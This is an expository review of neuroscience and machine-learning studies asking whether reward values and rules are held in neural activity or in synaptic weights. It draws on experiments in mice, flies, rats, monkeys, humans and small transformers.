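The team checked that the inhibitor worked as intended. In brain slices, stimulating single dendritic spines normally made them grow, but not under the light. The light did not change how readily the neurons fired. After 30 sessions, neurons in a mouse with the inhibitor encoded value about as well as those in a control mouse. This counts slightly against the idea that plasticity in this region builds the value code, but it is weak evidence because there was only one mouse in each condition.

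Slower learning in mice without plasticity in the orbitofrontal cortex has two possible explanations. The plasticity might build a good circuit over several weeks, or it might store the current values from trial to trial. If it stores the values, mice without it would follow reversals poorly however long they trained.

To find out, the team trained five more mice without blocking plasticity until their strategy had been stable for a week. They then blocked it on ten days, alternating with ten control days. If CaMKII-dependent synapses in this region had stored the current values, the mice should have had trouble following reversals on the blocked days, but there was no detectable change in their performance or their use of reward history.

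### Silencing the same region

In another group of expert mice, the team used light to excite inhibitory neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, which silenced the region on about 13% of trials. The silencing began half a second into the wait and lasted until the mouse could choose, roughly 6.5 to 9 seconds later. Across 43 sessions with six mice, it largely removed the influence of past rewards on the choice that followed. The mice fell back on a personal preference for one side rather than choosing at random. This preference drifted slowly over days and did not depend on which half of the brain the team silenced. Control mice that lacked the light-sensitive protein behaved normally under the same light.

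The plasticity and silencing results together match the predictions of meta-reinforcement learning. Slow improvement needed plasticity, while trial-by-trial adjustment needed neural activity but not the plasticity that the team had blocked. The silencing result shows that mice need activity in this region to use reward history, but not that the activity stores it. Even a value stored entirely in synapses can influence a choice only if neurons fire, so silencing should impair the choice wherever the value is stored.

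### What the block left untouched

The case for an activity-based memory therefore depends heavily on the null result in expert mice. Hattori and colleagues note that their inhibitor does not block plasticity that works without CaMKII, such as short-term changes in how much neurotransmitter a synapse releases, which can last from one trial to the next. They also point out that other regions, which the light did not reach, help maintain and update values.

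The brain also has less familiar kinds of plasticity. *ANN-like Synapses in the Brain Mediate Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) describes synapses that become more excitatory or more inhibitory with experience and help update dopamine signals during learning. A block in the orbitofrontal cortex would not necessarily affect such synapses elsewhere in the brain.

The null result also comes from only five mice. A test that counted only whether each mouse got better or worse on blocked days would give a two-sided p-value of 0.06 even if all five got worse, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold. The team's statistical model is more sensitive because it uses individual sessions, and the same inhibitor clearly affected mice that were still learning. CaMKII-dependent plasticity in this region therefore seems unlikely to make a large contribution, but the experiment could have missed a small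 one.

### Where was the value during the silence?

Hattori and colleagues report that the mice's reliance on reward history largely recovered on the trials after the silenced ones. If the values had been stored only in the activity of the orbitofrontal cortex, silencing the region for several seconds should have erased them, and the mice would have had to build up their estimates again.

Part of the recovery could come from a single new outcome. The light went off before the choice, so the mouse could still learn from whether it was rewarded. For a value learner with a learning rate of 0.3, the latest outcome accounts for about 36% of the total influence of the past five trials. If the silencing had erased the memory, roughly that share of the influence should have remained on the next trial. A much larger recovery would mean that information from before the silencing had survived.

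This is an inference from the recovery, and Hattori and colleagues do not draw it themselves. If it is right, the values could have survived in another region's activity, in synapses that the CaMKII inhibitor did not affect, or in orbitofrontal neurons that the light failed to silence. The first would still be an activity-based memory, but spread across several regions. The second would mean that fast weight changes carry the trial-by-trial learning after all.

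The same problem affects the main prediction of Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues. In their models, a value that rebounds after a disturbance must have been stored in the synapses, because the valuation network has nowhere else to recover it from. But in a brain, a connected region could restore the value through its own activity. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to simultaneously disturb all the regions that hold the value.

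Experiments on the medial prefrontal cortex suggest that this difficulty is real. *Time-dependent deployment of medial prefrontal cortical representations in male mice* (2026) found that neurons there represented past rewards and choices, but that the effect of silencing them on behaviour depended on the time between choices and on the reward rules. It concludes that the region carries out redundant computations, which influence behaviour only under some conditions. Silencing a region that has a redundant copy of information might therefore have no effect on behaviour, even if that copy is held in neural activity.

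In *Photoinhibition of the medial Prefrontal Cortex alters decision-making during foraging behavior*, Barezzi (2026) studied mice in a two-option task with waits of up to 30 seconds. The mice normally stayed with a rewarded option and switched only after a series of non-rewards. According to the poster abstract, silencing excitatory neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex during the wait, on 20% of trials, made the mice switch too often, especially when the evidence favoured staying. This again shows that the region helps turn past outcomes into choices. The most informative comparison would be on the next trial without silencing. If the mice returned to their earlier preference at once, the evidence must have survived the silencing. If they needed new rewards to rebuild that preference, the silenced activity probably held the evidence.

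### A similar test in the amygdala

Lee, Hennig and colleagues, in *Emergence of rapid value inference through meta-reinforcement learning*, found much the same pattern as Hattori and colleagues in a different brain region and with a different task. Mice smelled one of two odours, and water followed only one of them. The team measured how much each mouse licked before the water was due. In the stable task, the same odour always predicted water. In the dynamic task, the odours swapped roles in the middle of every session, and each session began with the rule in place at the end of the previous one.

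Training on reversals made the mice change their licking much faster. The table gives the time constant of each change, the number of trials needed to complete about 63% of it. "Inexperienced" covers the first day of the stable task and the first reversal.

| Change | Inexperienced mice | Experts in the dynamic task |
|---|---|---|
| Odour starts to predict water | 80.5 trials | 2.4 trials |
| Odour stops predicting water | 52.3 trials | 8.1 trials |

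The mice that learned faster also forgot faster. Mice in the stable task still told the odours apart on the first trial after an eight-day break, whereas experts in the dynamic task licked to both odours after a single day. When the team paused a session partway through, the experts' memory of the current rule had fallen to chance after 300 seconds. Dopamine responses to the odours faded similarly, so the forgetting affected more than licking.

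If persistent activity holds a memory and gradually drifts, we would expect the memory to fade within minutes. If the memory decayed with a time constant of 100 seconds, about 5% of it would be left after 300 seconds. But a short-lived change in synapses could fade just as quickly, so Lee and colleagues also interfered with the basolateral amygdala, a region that links cues to rewards.

They infused a drug that blocks CaMKII. It reduced the difference in licking between the two odours on the first day of the stable task, but had no effect in experts on the dynamic task. The team then tested whether the experts still used the amygdala, since plasticity somewhere else might have taken over. They silenced the amygdala for three seconds on 15% of trials, while the odour was present. This impaired both tasks, so the experts were still using it.

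One weakness of the comparison is that the two groups differed in both task and experience. The drug impaired mice forming an association for the first time, but not mice that had practised for 12 days. The results still show that plasticity in the amygdala matters less once an animal has learned how the rules change. But like the orbitofrontal experiment, they don't rule out plasticity without CaMKII or plasticity in other regions.

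In another experiment, closer to the disturbance that Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues proposed, Lee and colleagues disrupted activity in the amygdala before the odour arrived. This should damage the current rule if ongoing activity held it, but if synapses from odour-sensitive neurons held the value, activity could recover before the value was needed. The disruption preferentially impaired the rapid updating that the team attributes to activity. This is probably the best evidence so far that activity between trials carries information about the current rule, although it doesn't show that the amygdala holds the only copy.

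Lee and colleagues' computer model also improves on the one that Hattori and colleagues used. In the earlier model, weights changed only between sessions, so the networks could adapt within a session only through their activity. Part of their resemblance to the mice was therefore built in. Lee and colleagues let the weights change at every time step, and the networks still shifted from relying on weight change to relying on activity. When the weights were frozen, networks in the stable task could no longer update their values, but networks trained on repeated reversals could.

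### Matching in fruit flies

In fruit flies, the evidence points towards synaptic change. In *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila*, Rajagopalan, Darshan and colleagues (2023) placed single flies in a Y-shaped chamber, where each fly chose between two odours. They rewarded the flies by activating sugar-sensing neurons with light. Rewards were baited as in the mouse task, and their probabilities changed every 80 trials. The flies roughly followed the matching law, dividing their choices between the odours in proportion to the rewards they had received from each. Under this law, a fly that gets 30 rewards from one odour and 10 from the other chooses the first odour three times as often.

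The odours activate neurons called Kenyon cells in a part of the fly brain known as the mushroom body. These cells connect to output neurons that make the fly turn away from an odour. A plasticity rule that produces matching is

Δw = −ηS(R − R̄),

where S is the Kenyon cells' activity, R is the reward, R̄ is the recent average reward and η is a learning rate. The minus sign is there because an unexpectedly good reward weakens the synapse, which makes the fly more likely to accept the odour. The weights stop changing, on average, when both odours pay R̄ per choice. This happens, for instance, when 60 choices of one odour bring 30 rewards and 20 choices of the other bring 10, which is exact matching. Without R̄ in the formula, every reward would push the synapses in the same direction until they reached their limit, and the fly would end up choosing both odours about equally often.

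The team tested the rule by activating dopamine neurons directly instead of the sugar-sensing neurons, so that the reward signal was the same whether or not the fly expected a reward. The rule without R̄ then predicts a preference that levels off at about 75% when only one odour is rewarded, and no preference when the baiting chances are 80% and 20%. The flies behaved much as predicted. In the task with changing rewards, matching became far weaker.

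The team also removed a dopamine receptor that the Kenyon cells need for plasticity. Six flies without it showed no detectable learning, while seven controls learned. The task was simpler, with one odour always rewarded and the other never rewarded. The experiment shows that linking an odour to a reward depends on the receptor, but it did not test matching directly. Removing a receptor could also affect how the cells fire. The light-activated inhibitor in mice was less likely to do this because it acted only briefly. The case that matching in flies requires synaptic plasticity therefore depends on both the receptor experiment and the way matching changed when the team overrode the dopamine signal.

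Rajagopalan and colleagues accept that a mechanism without plasticity could also produce matching, and they propose a test that removes baiting. Suppose one odour is rewarded 60% of the time and the other 30%, whatever the fly chose before. The two odours can then never yield equal reward per choice, so the plasticity rule leads the fly to choose the better one every time. Mice tested without baiting often divide their choices in proportion to the reward chances, which here would mean choosing the better odour two-thirds of the time. If flies did the same, that would be evidence against the plasticity rule. But if flies always chose the better odour, that would not rule out an activity-based learner, because a well-trained one could end up doing the same.

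The fly and mouse results do not necessarily conflict. The flies experienced only three sets of reward probabilities and took 15 to 20 trials to adjust to a change, whereas the expert mice had practised for weeks. Lee and colleagues' inexperienced mice also depended on plasticity. The flies were also learning about odours, and synapses from odour-sensitive neurons can store a value while no odour is present and the neurons are quiet. A brain may use one route for a new association and the other for a familiar kind of change, so an experiment at a single stage of training could miss one of them.

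### Choosing a manipulation

The table lists what each store predicts for the main manipulations and measurements, and how a result could mislead.

| Manipulation or measurement | If activity holds the current value | If synapses hold the current value | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push activity along the value direction between trials | Choices stay shifted until new outcomes correct them | Activity and choices rebound | Another region restores the value; the push is too weak or points the wrong way |
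| Silence a region between trials, then test the next undisturbed trial | Earlier reward history is lost | Earlier reward history returns | Another region keeps a copy; some neurons keep firing |
| Silence a region during the choice | The choice is impaired | The choice is impaired | The result shows that the region is needed, not where the value is |
| Block plasticity while an animal learns the task over weeks | Improvement is slower if plasticity builds the circuit | Improvement is slower | The result fits both stores |
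| Block plasticity in expert animals | They still follow reversals | They stop following reversals | The drug or light misses the relevant synapses; too few animals |
| Lengthen the wait between trials | The value drifts or fades | The value lasts as long as the synaptic change | Short-lived synaptic changes also fade within minutes |
| Measure whether the prediction error is specific to one action | It must be specific | It can be global or specific | Only a purely global signal separates the models |
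| Compare the timescale of fluctuations at high and low values | It stays the same | It lengthens as the value rises | Differences between neurons look like changes within them |
| Block feedback from the choice circuit to the value circuit | Learning continues | Learning stops | The block also disturbs the choice itself |

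## What happens in the brain when the rules change?

When a rat works out a new rule, its prefrontal neurons often change their firing within a few trials, at about the time the rat's performance jumps. This change looks like a network moving from one activity state to another while its connections stay fixed, but it could also result from a change in weights, because electrodes record firing, not synaptic strength.

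### Sudden shifts in rat prefrontal cortex

The 2010 experiment by Durstewitz, Vittoz and colleagues is the best-known example. *Statistical approaches for reconstructing neuro-cognitive dynamics from high-dimensional neural recordings* (Durstewitz and Balaguer-Ballester, 2010) explains its design and analysis. Each rat began with 20 trials of a familiar rule, which was to press the lever under a light. The reward then switched, without any signal, to the lever on one fixed side. The rats had never experienced a rule change before. They learned the new rule within a day, so the electrodes could record from the same neurons throughout.

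Once a rat had mastered a rule, the combined firing of its recorded neurons stayed within a region typical of that rule. For each trial, the team measured how far the current activity was from the old rule's region and from the new rule's, allowing for the normal scatter within each. They then calculated S, the distance to the old region minus the distance to the new one. In one rat, S rose steeply around trial 74, whereas gradual learning would have raised it slowly from trial to trial.

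The team located such a change in noisy data by adding up the deviations of S from its mean. Suppose S is −1 on six trials and +1 on the next six. The running total falls to −6 and then climbs back to 0, and its lowest point marks the change. A gradual rise in S also produces a lowest point, so the team also fitted a model that assumes the network is in one of two hidden states on every trial. In the same rat, the probability of the new state rose from 10% to 90% in about two trials.

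Firing rates also fluctuate slowly for other reasons, and these fluctuations can look like a step. As a control, the team generated artificial series with the same values and slow fluctuations but no consistent change in level. The real step was significantly larger than in the artificial series in about half of the 13 data sets, and the team could place it within a range of about six trials. The neural and behavioural change points agreed closely in 11 of the 13. The timing result is therefore strong, but the evidence that the neural change was abrupt is clear in only about half of the animals.

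Other recordings suggest that the shift happens in several brain areas at once. *Ventral Tegmental Area Dopamine Neural Activity Switches Simultaneously with Rule Representations* (2025) reports that dopamine neurons change their activity at the same time as rule representations change in the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus. Maggi, Peyrache and Humphries (2018), in *An ensemble code in medial prefrontal cortex links prior events to outcomes*, studied rats learning rules in a Y-shaped maze. A similar pattern of prefrontal activity returned after rewarded choices, but reliably only just before the rats' performance abruptly improved, and it soon faded. The pattern could be a short-term memory of what led to the reward, or it could help strengthen the right synapses.

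Abrupt shifts also occur when an animal has no rule to learn. According to *Abrupt changes in the patterns and complexity of anterior cingulate cortex activity*, rat prefrontal activity switches to a different pattern within about a second as the animal runs from a decision point to a food cup. It also changes abruptly when the rat moves to a different place.

### Why learning looks gradual on average

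Suppose five rats each jump from 50% to 90% correct in a single trial, at trials 40, 55, 70, 85 and 100. Their average climbs from 50% to 90% over 60 trials, although no rat learned gradually. Averaging one animal's trials by session has a similar effect. If a mouse makes the same jump a third of the way through a 300-trial session, its score for that session is 77%. Its scores over three sessions might be 50%, 77% and 90%, which looks like steady progress.

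Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022) argue in *Slow or sudden* that such averaging has led neuroscientists to overestimate how gradual learning is. They recommend lining up the learning curves at the trial where each animal reaches a criterion, instead of at the start of training. But this can make learning look more abrupt than it is, because a lucky run of correct choices can push a slowly improving animal over the criterion. Controls like the artificial series in the 2010 experiment are needed to rule that out.

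Performance can also lag behind knowledge. Moore and Kuchibhotla describe an experiment in which mice learned to lick after one tone and not after another. Early in training, the mice told the tones apart better on occasional trials when no reward was available than on ordinary trials. They had learned more than they showed on ordinary trials, where the prospect of water may have made them too eager to lick. A jump in performance may therefore mark when an animal starts to use something it learned earlier.

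### How slow weight change can cause a jump

Imagine that two rules compete for control of behaviour, and that synapses store the strength of each. Let d be the strength of the new rule minus that of the old one, and suppose that learning raises d by 0.02 per trial, from −1 to +1 over 100 trials. If the competition is sharp, the chance of following the new rule might be

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−20d)).

It rises from 10% to 90% as d goes from −0.11 to +0.11, which takes only 11 of the 100 trials. An experimenter would see a long period without progress, then a jump, although the synapses changed by the same amount on every trial.

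Durstewitz and colleagues point out that even a brief change in synapses could also push a network across a bifurcation. Conversely, an activity-based memory doesn't have to produce a jump. If a network infers the rule through its activity and each outcome is weak evidence, its estimate of the rule will shift gradually.

### Returning to a known rule

Animals can switch quickly between rules they know well. In *Macaque anterior cingulate cortex deactivation impairs performance*, monkeys alternated between looking towards a spot and looking away from it. The rule changed without warning after 15 to 25 correct trials, and the monkeys usually noticed within about four trials. In *Rule-based modulation of a sensorimotor transformation across cortical areas*, mice switched between responding to a touch and responding to a light three to five times per session. Activity in their motor cortex tracked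 the switch before each stimulus arrived, so the new rule had already changed the state of the network.

Bouchacourt, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022), in *Fast rule switching and slow rule updating in a perceptual categorization task*, found fast and slow adaptation in the same task. Two monkeys saw coloured shapes and answered by looking at one of four corners. There were three rules:

- Judge the shape, and look along the falling diagonal (upper left or lower right).
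- Judge the colour, and look along the falling diagonal.
- Judge the colour, and look along the rising diagonal (lower left or upper right).

The screen flashed when the rule changed but did not show which rule came next. The diagonal changed every time, so the rising-diagonal rule alternated with one of the other two.

Both monkeys found the right diagonal almost at once. They also did well on the rising-diagonal rule from the start, and one monkey answered 81% of first trials correctly. The two rules on the falling diagonal were harder. After 50 trials, the same monkey was only at 77% on the shape rule and 78% on the colour rule, although it had practised all three rules until its behaviour was stable.

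The team compared three models with the monkeys' choices. The first relearned the links between stimuli and responses step by step in each block. The second had all three rules and only inferred which was in force. The third, a hybrid, inferred the diagonal but also slowly adjusted a separate set of links for each one. The table gives the results for one monkey, and its last two rows cover early trials on the falling diagonal.

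| | Monkey | Step-by-step learning | Inference | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape-rule blocks with the right diagonal found within five trials | 97% | 58% | 89% | 91% |
| Correct when both falling-diagonal rules require the same answer | 94% | 45% | 75% | 92% |
| Correct when they require opposite answers | 57% | 62% | 72% | 61% |

The last two rows explain why learning on the falling diagonal was slow. The hybrid has only one set of links for that diagonal, so each block of the shape rule partly overwrites the colour rule, and vice versa. It has to relearn only the stimuli on which the two rules disagree, which are the same ones the monkeys had trouble with. On the rising diagonal, no second rule competes for the links, so they survive from one block to the next.

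This is a mild form of catastrophic forgetting in well-trained animals. The monkeys seem to have divided the task into two contexts when it had three, which protected one rule and left the other two to interfere with each other. Bouchacourt and colleagues studied only behaviour, so their results don't show whether the fast inference happens through neural activity and the slow adjustment through changes in synapses. They suggest that the prefrontal cortex might do the inferring while the basal ganglia adjust the links, or that one region might do both.

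### Rules that are new only to the experimenter

A sudden jump is harder to explain when the rule is new, because the animal has no stored solution to return to. Bähner, Popov and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract rule learning promotes cognitive flexibility in complex environments across species*, propose that rats guess the rule. In their task, a light appeared above one of two levers, and a clicking sound came from above the same lever or the other one. The rats had no earlier training on any of the eight possible rules, which included following the light, avoiding the sound, always pressing left, and alternating between sides.

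The typical rat went from poor to good performance in a single trial. A rat that learned the best response to each of the 16 combinations of light, sound, last choice and last outcome would have improved gradually. Bähner and colleagues searched each rat's choices for runs that fitted one of eight simple strategies better than chance. The rats tried a median of seven strategies, for about 14 trials at a time. At the start of a run, they also turned their heads abruptly towards the relevant cue. They tested strategies even when rewards were random and no strategy could help.

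The method left about 36% of trials unexplained, and it detects short runs less reliably than long ones. Still, measures of how a rat used its strategies, including when it first tried the right one and how often it returned to bad ones, accounted for about 80% of the variation in learning time in a statistical model that also included the rule the rat had to learn. Thirty-one people doing a version of the task behaved in much the same way.

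These results cast doubt on whether the rule in the 2010 experiment was new to the rats. Those rats had never needed to press one side regardless of the light, but rats in Bähner and colleagues' task tried that strategy without any training. The sudden shift in prefrontal activity might therefore reflect the rats selecting a familiar strategy, which could happen through activity alone. The rats would still have to remember that the strategy works, and that memory could be stored in their synapses.

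Many rats never alternated between sides until a rule rewarded it, so Bähner and colleagues conclude that animals form new strategies as well as using existing ones. Rewarded strategies carried over to later tasks. Rats with earlier training on alternation tried it sooner when rewards became random, and those that kept using it were slower to learn to avoid the sound. Weight change would be expected to produce such a lasting effect of past reward, although the team did not test for weight change.

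In nine of the rats, a decoder could distinguish between pairs of strategies from prefrontal activity, even between trials. Its accuracy peaked at 81% shortly after the levers appeared, and its average accuracy never fell below about 64% during the 20-second wait between trials, where guessing would give 50%. Before the levers appeared, a decoder trained only on left presses worked equally well on right presses, and vice versa, so the signal was more abstract than a planned movement. This continuous signal could be the memory of the current strategy. It could also be a readout of values stored in synapses, as could the steady firing in mice waiting between choices.

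### Rats that learned to expect depletion

In the preprint *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) followed prefrontal activity over days while rats learned how rewards change. They analysed four rats and excluded a fifth because it had been trained differently and the behavioural model fitted it poorly.

The maze had three Y-shaped patches, each with two reward ports. Every port had a basic reward chance of 20%, 50% or 80%. For the first week or two, these chances changed without warning every 60 trials. The team then kept the basic chances fixed within each session but added a depletion rule. When a rat went back and forth between the two ports of one patch, the ports' reward chances fell, and they recovered only once the rat moved to another patch. Each rat completed about 9,500 trials under this rule.

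At first, the rats stayed in a patch until the rewards ran out. By days 5 to 7 they were leaving sooner, often straight after a reward. Some would leave the best patch, visit a poorer one once and then return, even if that visit had paid off. A learner guided only by recent rewards would have little reason to do this. The team fitted a behavioural model with a depletion factor, where 1 means that the rat expects no depletion. The fitted factor started near 1 and fell to about 0.8, the true value.

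Probes recorded 70 to 500 neurons per day in the medial prefrontal cortex. The team looked for signals of "switch value", which is high when the other patches look better than the current one. Depending on the rat, 30% to 90% of neurons carried this signal, usually mixed with information about the rat's position on its route. The signal's average strength did not change systematically as the rats learned the depletion rule.

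The way the whole population's activity unfolded over a trial changed. To measure this, the team trained decoders to estimate switch value from the firing of many neurons at once. As a rat used up a patch, the decoded value rose until the rat left. A rat that later returned to that patch should expect the rewards to have recovered, so the switch value should be low again. On the first day of the new rule, the decoded value was only slightly lower on return. By days 5 to 7, it was much lower on return, even before the rat could know whether it would get a reward. This stronger reset appeared in three of the four rats.

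The effect of rewards on the decoded switch value also changed. Early on, a reward lowered the value and a missing reward raised it, as in ordinary value learning. Later, the value rose after either outcome, which makes sense if every visit brings the patch closer to depletion.

The decoders learned from values estimated by the behavioural model, so part of the result could have come from that model. To guard against this, the team trained the decoders without the trials on which the rat changed patches. This safeguard works well for the reset result but less well for the result about rewards, because one side of that comparison uses trials within a patch, the kind the decoders learned from. But an analysis of the population's main patterns of activity, which grouped trials by how close they were to a change of patch, showed similar changes.

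The reset is hard to explain if synapses store a single value for each patch and change only after a reward prediction error. The learner's estimate for a depleted patch would stay low, because it had received no outcome there since. But synapses could store separate values for a fresh patch and a depleted one. Entering a patch after an absence would then change the input to the network, and the network would read out the higher value.

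Sun and colleagues interpret their results as support for meta-reinforcement learning. The slow reorganisation over several days fits this interpretation, but they did not measure synapses, and their recordings do not show what caused the reorganisation.

### Inferring the context through the thalamus

An animal that has stored several rules still has to work out which one applies. A loop between the prefrontal cortex and the mediodorsal thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, could do this without changing any weights.

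Suppose a rat alternates between two known rules, following the light and always pressing left. Both rules require pressing left when the light is on the left, so the outcome gives evidence about which rule is in force only when the light is on the right. Suppose also that a correct press is rewarded 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. When the rat follows a light on the right and gets nothing, the odds in favour of the "left" rule are multiplied by nine.

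Prefrontal neurons that respond to combinations of light, press and outcome could pass this evidence to two groups of thalamic neurons, one for each rule. Each group would need to hold a running total, for instance by exciting the cortical neurons that excite it. Every informative failure adds ln 9, or about 2.2, to the log odds of the "left" rule. For a rat that starts out 99% sure of the light rule, these log odds begin at −4.6. They rise to −0.2 after two such failures and to +2.0 after three, which is an 88% probability that the rule is "left". Because only half of the trials are informative, the switch takes about six trials on average.

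The two groups would also inhibit each other until one dominates. The dominant group would then excite the prefrontal neurons suited to its rule and suppress the others, so the next light would affect behaviour differently. This could also protect memories. If plasticity requires active neurons, learning under one rule would leave the synapses of neurons the thalamus has silenced mostly unchanged. Bouchacourt and colleagues' monkeys behaved as if they had one such group for each diagonal, and so no protection between the two rules that shared a diagonal.

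The loop can work with fixed weights only after the thalamic neurons have learned which combinations indicate which rule. If the synapses from cortex to thalamus also changed within a few trials, inferring the context would partly depend on weight change. Bähner and colleagues recorded from the cortex, and Sun and colleagues analysed only cortical neurons, so neither study tests this circuit.

### Different neurons for different rules

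In the cortex, somewhat different neurons are active under different rules. In *Joint sparse coding and temporal dynamics support context reconfiguration*, Shi, Che and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings from mice that sorted striped patterns first by one feature (stripe width or angle) and later by the other. They compared only patterns that required the same response under both rules. Of the 100 most active prefrontal neurons under one rule, 32 were also among the 100 most active under the other, compared with about 61 in shuffled data.

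This could greatly reduce interference. If synapses change only between two highly active neurons, learning the second rule would affect a synapse within the first rule's group only when both of its neurons belong to both groups. That is about 10% of those synapses if the groups share 32 neurons, and about 37% if they share 61.

Shi and colleagues tested the idea in artificial networks. Spiking networks, whose units stay silent until their input passes a threshold and keep a trace of recent input, forgot less than conventional networks of the same capacity. Adding thresholds to a conventional network reduced forgetting, and adding the trace as well reduced it further, but the trace alone did not help. However, conventional networks often learned new tasks in fewer passes through the data. All these networks learned by changing their weights, so the simulations show how sparse activity can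 reduce forgetting when weights change, but not how it could replace weight change.

The mice took several sessions to relearn the task after the rule changed, whereas a well-practised switch takes only a few trials. Their neural activity might have drifted over that time even if the rule had stayed the same. Comparing two sessions under the same rule, equally far apart in time, would show how much of the separation is due to drift. *Fluid network dynamics in the prefrontal cortex during multiple strategy switching* reports an experiment that avoids most of this problem because rats faced several rules in a single session. Prefrontal activity there also tended to form a separate cluster for each rule, but trials under the same rule were close together in time, so drift could still have contributed.

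### What recordings can establish

Recordings can show when a neural change happens and which explanations it contradicts, as with the early reset in Sun and colleagues' rats, but they cannot show that a region is necessary. The macaque study therefore also included cooling the anterior cingulate cortex, which worsened the monkeys' performance.

Recordings are much less informative about where the memory is stored. In Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues' synaptic model, activity settles at I/(1 − w), where I is the input and w is the connection strength. Doubling I doubles the activity, and so does raising w from 0.5 to 0.75, so an electrode would record the same firing rate in both cases.

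In principle, an experimenter could use the neurons' natural fluctuations to tell the two cases apart, since only stronger connections would make the fluctuations last longer. In a real brain, though, a change in arousal or in input from another region might also alter the fluctuations. The evidence would be much stronger if the experimenter also blocked plasticity, or disturbed the activity directly and watched whether it returned.

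## What decides whether people and transformers learn in context or in weights?

Experimenters can tell exactly when a transformer's weights change, which they can't do for a living brain. They can freeze the weights and use the network's answers to test whether it relies on the current input or on memory. People can take much the same tests. Several groups have run these tests since 2022, and their main finding is that reliance on the input or on memory depends on how repetitive the training was.

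### Three kinds of test

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, explain the tests with an example from language learning. On each trial, a learner sees a short list of French words with their English translations and must then translate one of them, such as "chat". The learner can look the word up in the list or, after enough practice, remember it. Scores during practice don't show which of these the learner is doing, so the experimenter adds three tests without feedback:

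- The list and the question use new words, for instance German ones. Only the context can supply the answer.
- The question is "chat" again, but the list doesn't contain it. Only memory can supply the answer.
- The list contains "chat" with a different translation, "kitty". The answer shows whether context or memory wins when they conflict.

### From diverse to repetitive training

In the experiments, 530 people saw pictures and digits instead of words. Seven pictures and seven digits alternated around a ring, with a copy of one of the pictures in the middle. The correct digit was always three steps clockwise from the matching picture in the ring. Participants weren't told this "+3 steps" rule, but they saw the correct digit after each answer. They could either discover the rule or memorise which digit went with which picture.

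The team varied how often each picture appeared in the middle. The k-th most common picture appeared with a frequency proportional to 1/k^s, where s is the skew. With a skew of 0, each of the 150 training trials had a different picture in the middle. The most common picture appeared 25 times with a skew of 1, 92 times with a skew of 2, and 139 times with a skew of 4, where only two other pictures appeared in the remaining 11 trials.

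In the first experiment, about 30 people trained at each of these four skews. By the end of training they answered about 86% of trials correctly, with no detectable difference between skews, but their test results differed greatly between skews. The table compares the two extremes for people and for small transformers that the team trained on a version of the task. Guessing would give 10% accuracy.

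| Test | People, skew 0 | People, skew 4 | Transformers, skew 0 | Transformers, skew 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New picture, answer in the ring | 85.7% | 17.0% | about 100% | about 10% |
| Old picture, answer only in memory | 7.3% | 97.4% | about 10% | nearly 100% |

Both people and transformers switched between in-context and in-weights learning at a skew of about 1. Results on the conflict trials followed the same pattern, and a preregistered replication with 120 new people confirmed the main effects.

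Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield found that at a skew of 1, individual transformers learned either in context or in weights, and only the average of many networks showed both. Some earlier studies had reported that transformers learn both ways at this skew. Across all the skews, only about 4% of people did well on both tests. About 7% of transformers beat chance on both, but on the context test they had only learned to pick one of the digits in the ring at random.

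The human memory scores are less impressive than they look, because the memory test drew its pictures with the same skew as the training. With a skew of 4, about 92% of the questions were about a single picture, so a person could score over 90% by remembering one digit. With a skew of 0, the test asked about pictures that the person had seen in the middle only once. The transformers provide a fairer comparison. They trained on 640,000 sequences with 16,384 possible pictures, so even with a skew of 0, each picture was the question roughly 39 times. Yet they retained nothing usable about its digit. However, the networks were tiny and may not have had room to memorise so many pairs.

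More surprisingly, most people who trained with a skew of 4 could not find the digit for a new picture. The "+3 steps" rule had held on all 150 of their trials, and they knew from the instructions that a rule existed. But they had already scored nearly perfectly by memorising one digit, so they had little reason to look for the rule.

To see how people found their answers, the team blurred the ring for another 40 participants, who could see it clearly only through a small window they moved with the mouse. On tests with new pictures, people trained with a skew of 0 visited the matching picture on 84.5% of trials and the correct digit on 82.8%, compared with 43.0% and 32.6% for people trained with a skew of 2. The first group's search resembles that of an induction head, except that the transformer attaches every picture to its digit, all at once, before it searches, while people find the matching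 picture first and look up only its digit.

The type of network also matters. A feed-forward network and a recurrent one, each with about as many parameters as the transformer, learned the training task but never learned to use the context reliably. Showing the recurrent network the question before the ring did not help. This failure is probably specific to this task and these small networks, since Wang and colleagues' recurrent networks adapted in context to bandit tasks, which can be solved by keeping a few running totals.

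### Learning both ways, and in which order

If repetition favours memory and diversity favours the context, training that combines them might produce learners who can use both memory and the context. In the second experiment, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield gave 50 people 120 trials in random order. In half the trials, people were asked about pictures from the diverse distribution, and in the other half, about pictures from a distribution with a skew of 2. The participants averaged 65.6% on the context test and 57.4% on the memory test.

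These averages could come from two separate groups, each good at one test, so the team also looked at individuals. Seventeen of the 50 people (34%) did well on both tests, as did 31 of 50 transformers (62%). The mixture works better than a skew of 1 even though both contain common and rare pictures. This may be because a few pictures in the mixture are common enough to be worth memorising, while half of its trials still can't be solved from memory.

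The order of training affected people and transformers differently. In the third experiment, two groups of 50 people saw the same mixture in opposite orders. People who began with the diverse half did better on the context test than people who began with the repetitive half, and they followed the context more often in conflict trials. The two groups did equally well on the memory test. (The paper's methods section swaps the labels of the two orders, but its results and discussion agree that starting with diversity helped.)

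Transformers trained in either order ended up with only one strategy. Those that began with diverse examples learned to use the context, then lost this ability as they memorised the repeated pictures, while those that began with repetition lost what they had memorised as they learned to use the context. This catastrophic forgetting erased a way of solving the task as well as particular facts.

The human advantage from early diversity is real but modest. The team had predicted it from pilot data, and the difference on the context test remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.019). The evidence that early diversity produces more people who can do both is weak. The p-value was 0.036, but the Bayes factor, which compares how well models with and without the effect fit the data, was 0.97, so the two fit about equally well. Two further groups, whose diverse and repetitive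 blocks alternated, did not differ detectably from the others.

### Why in-context learning can fade

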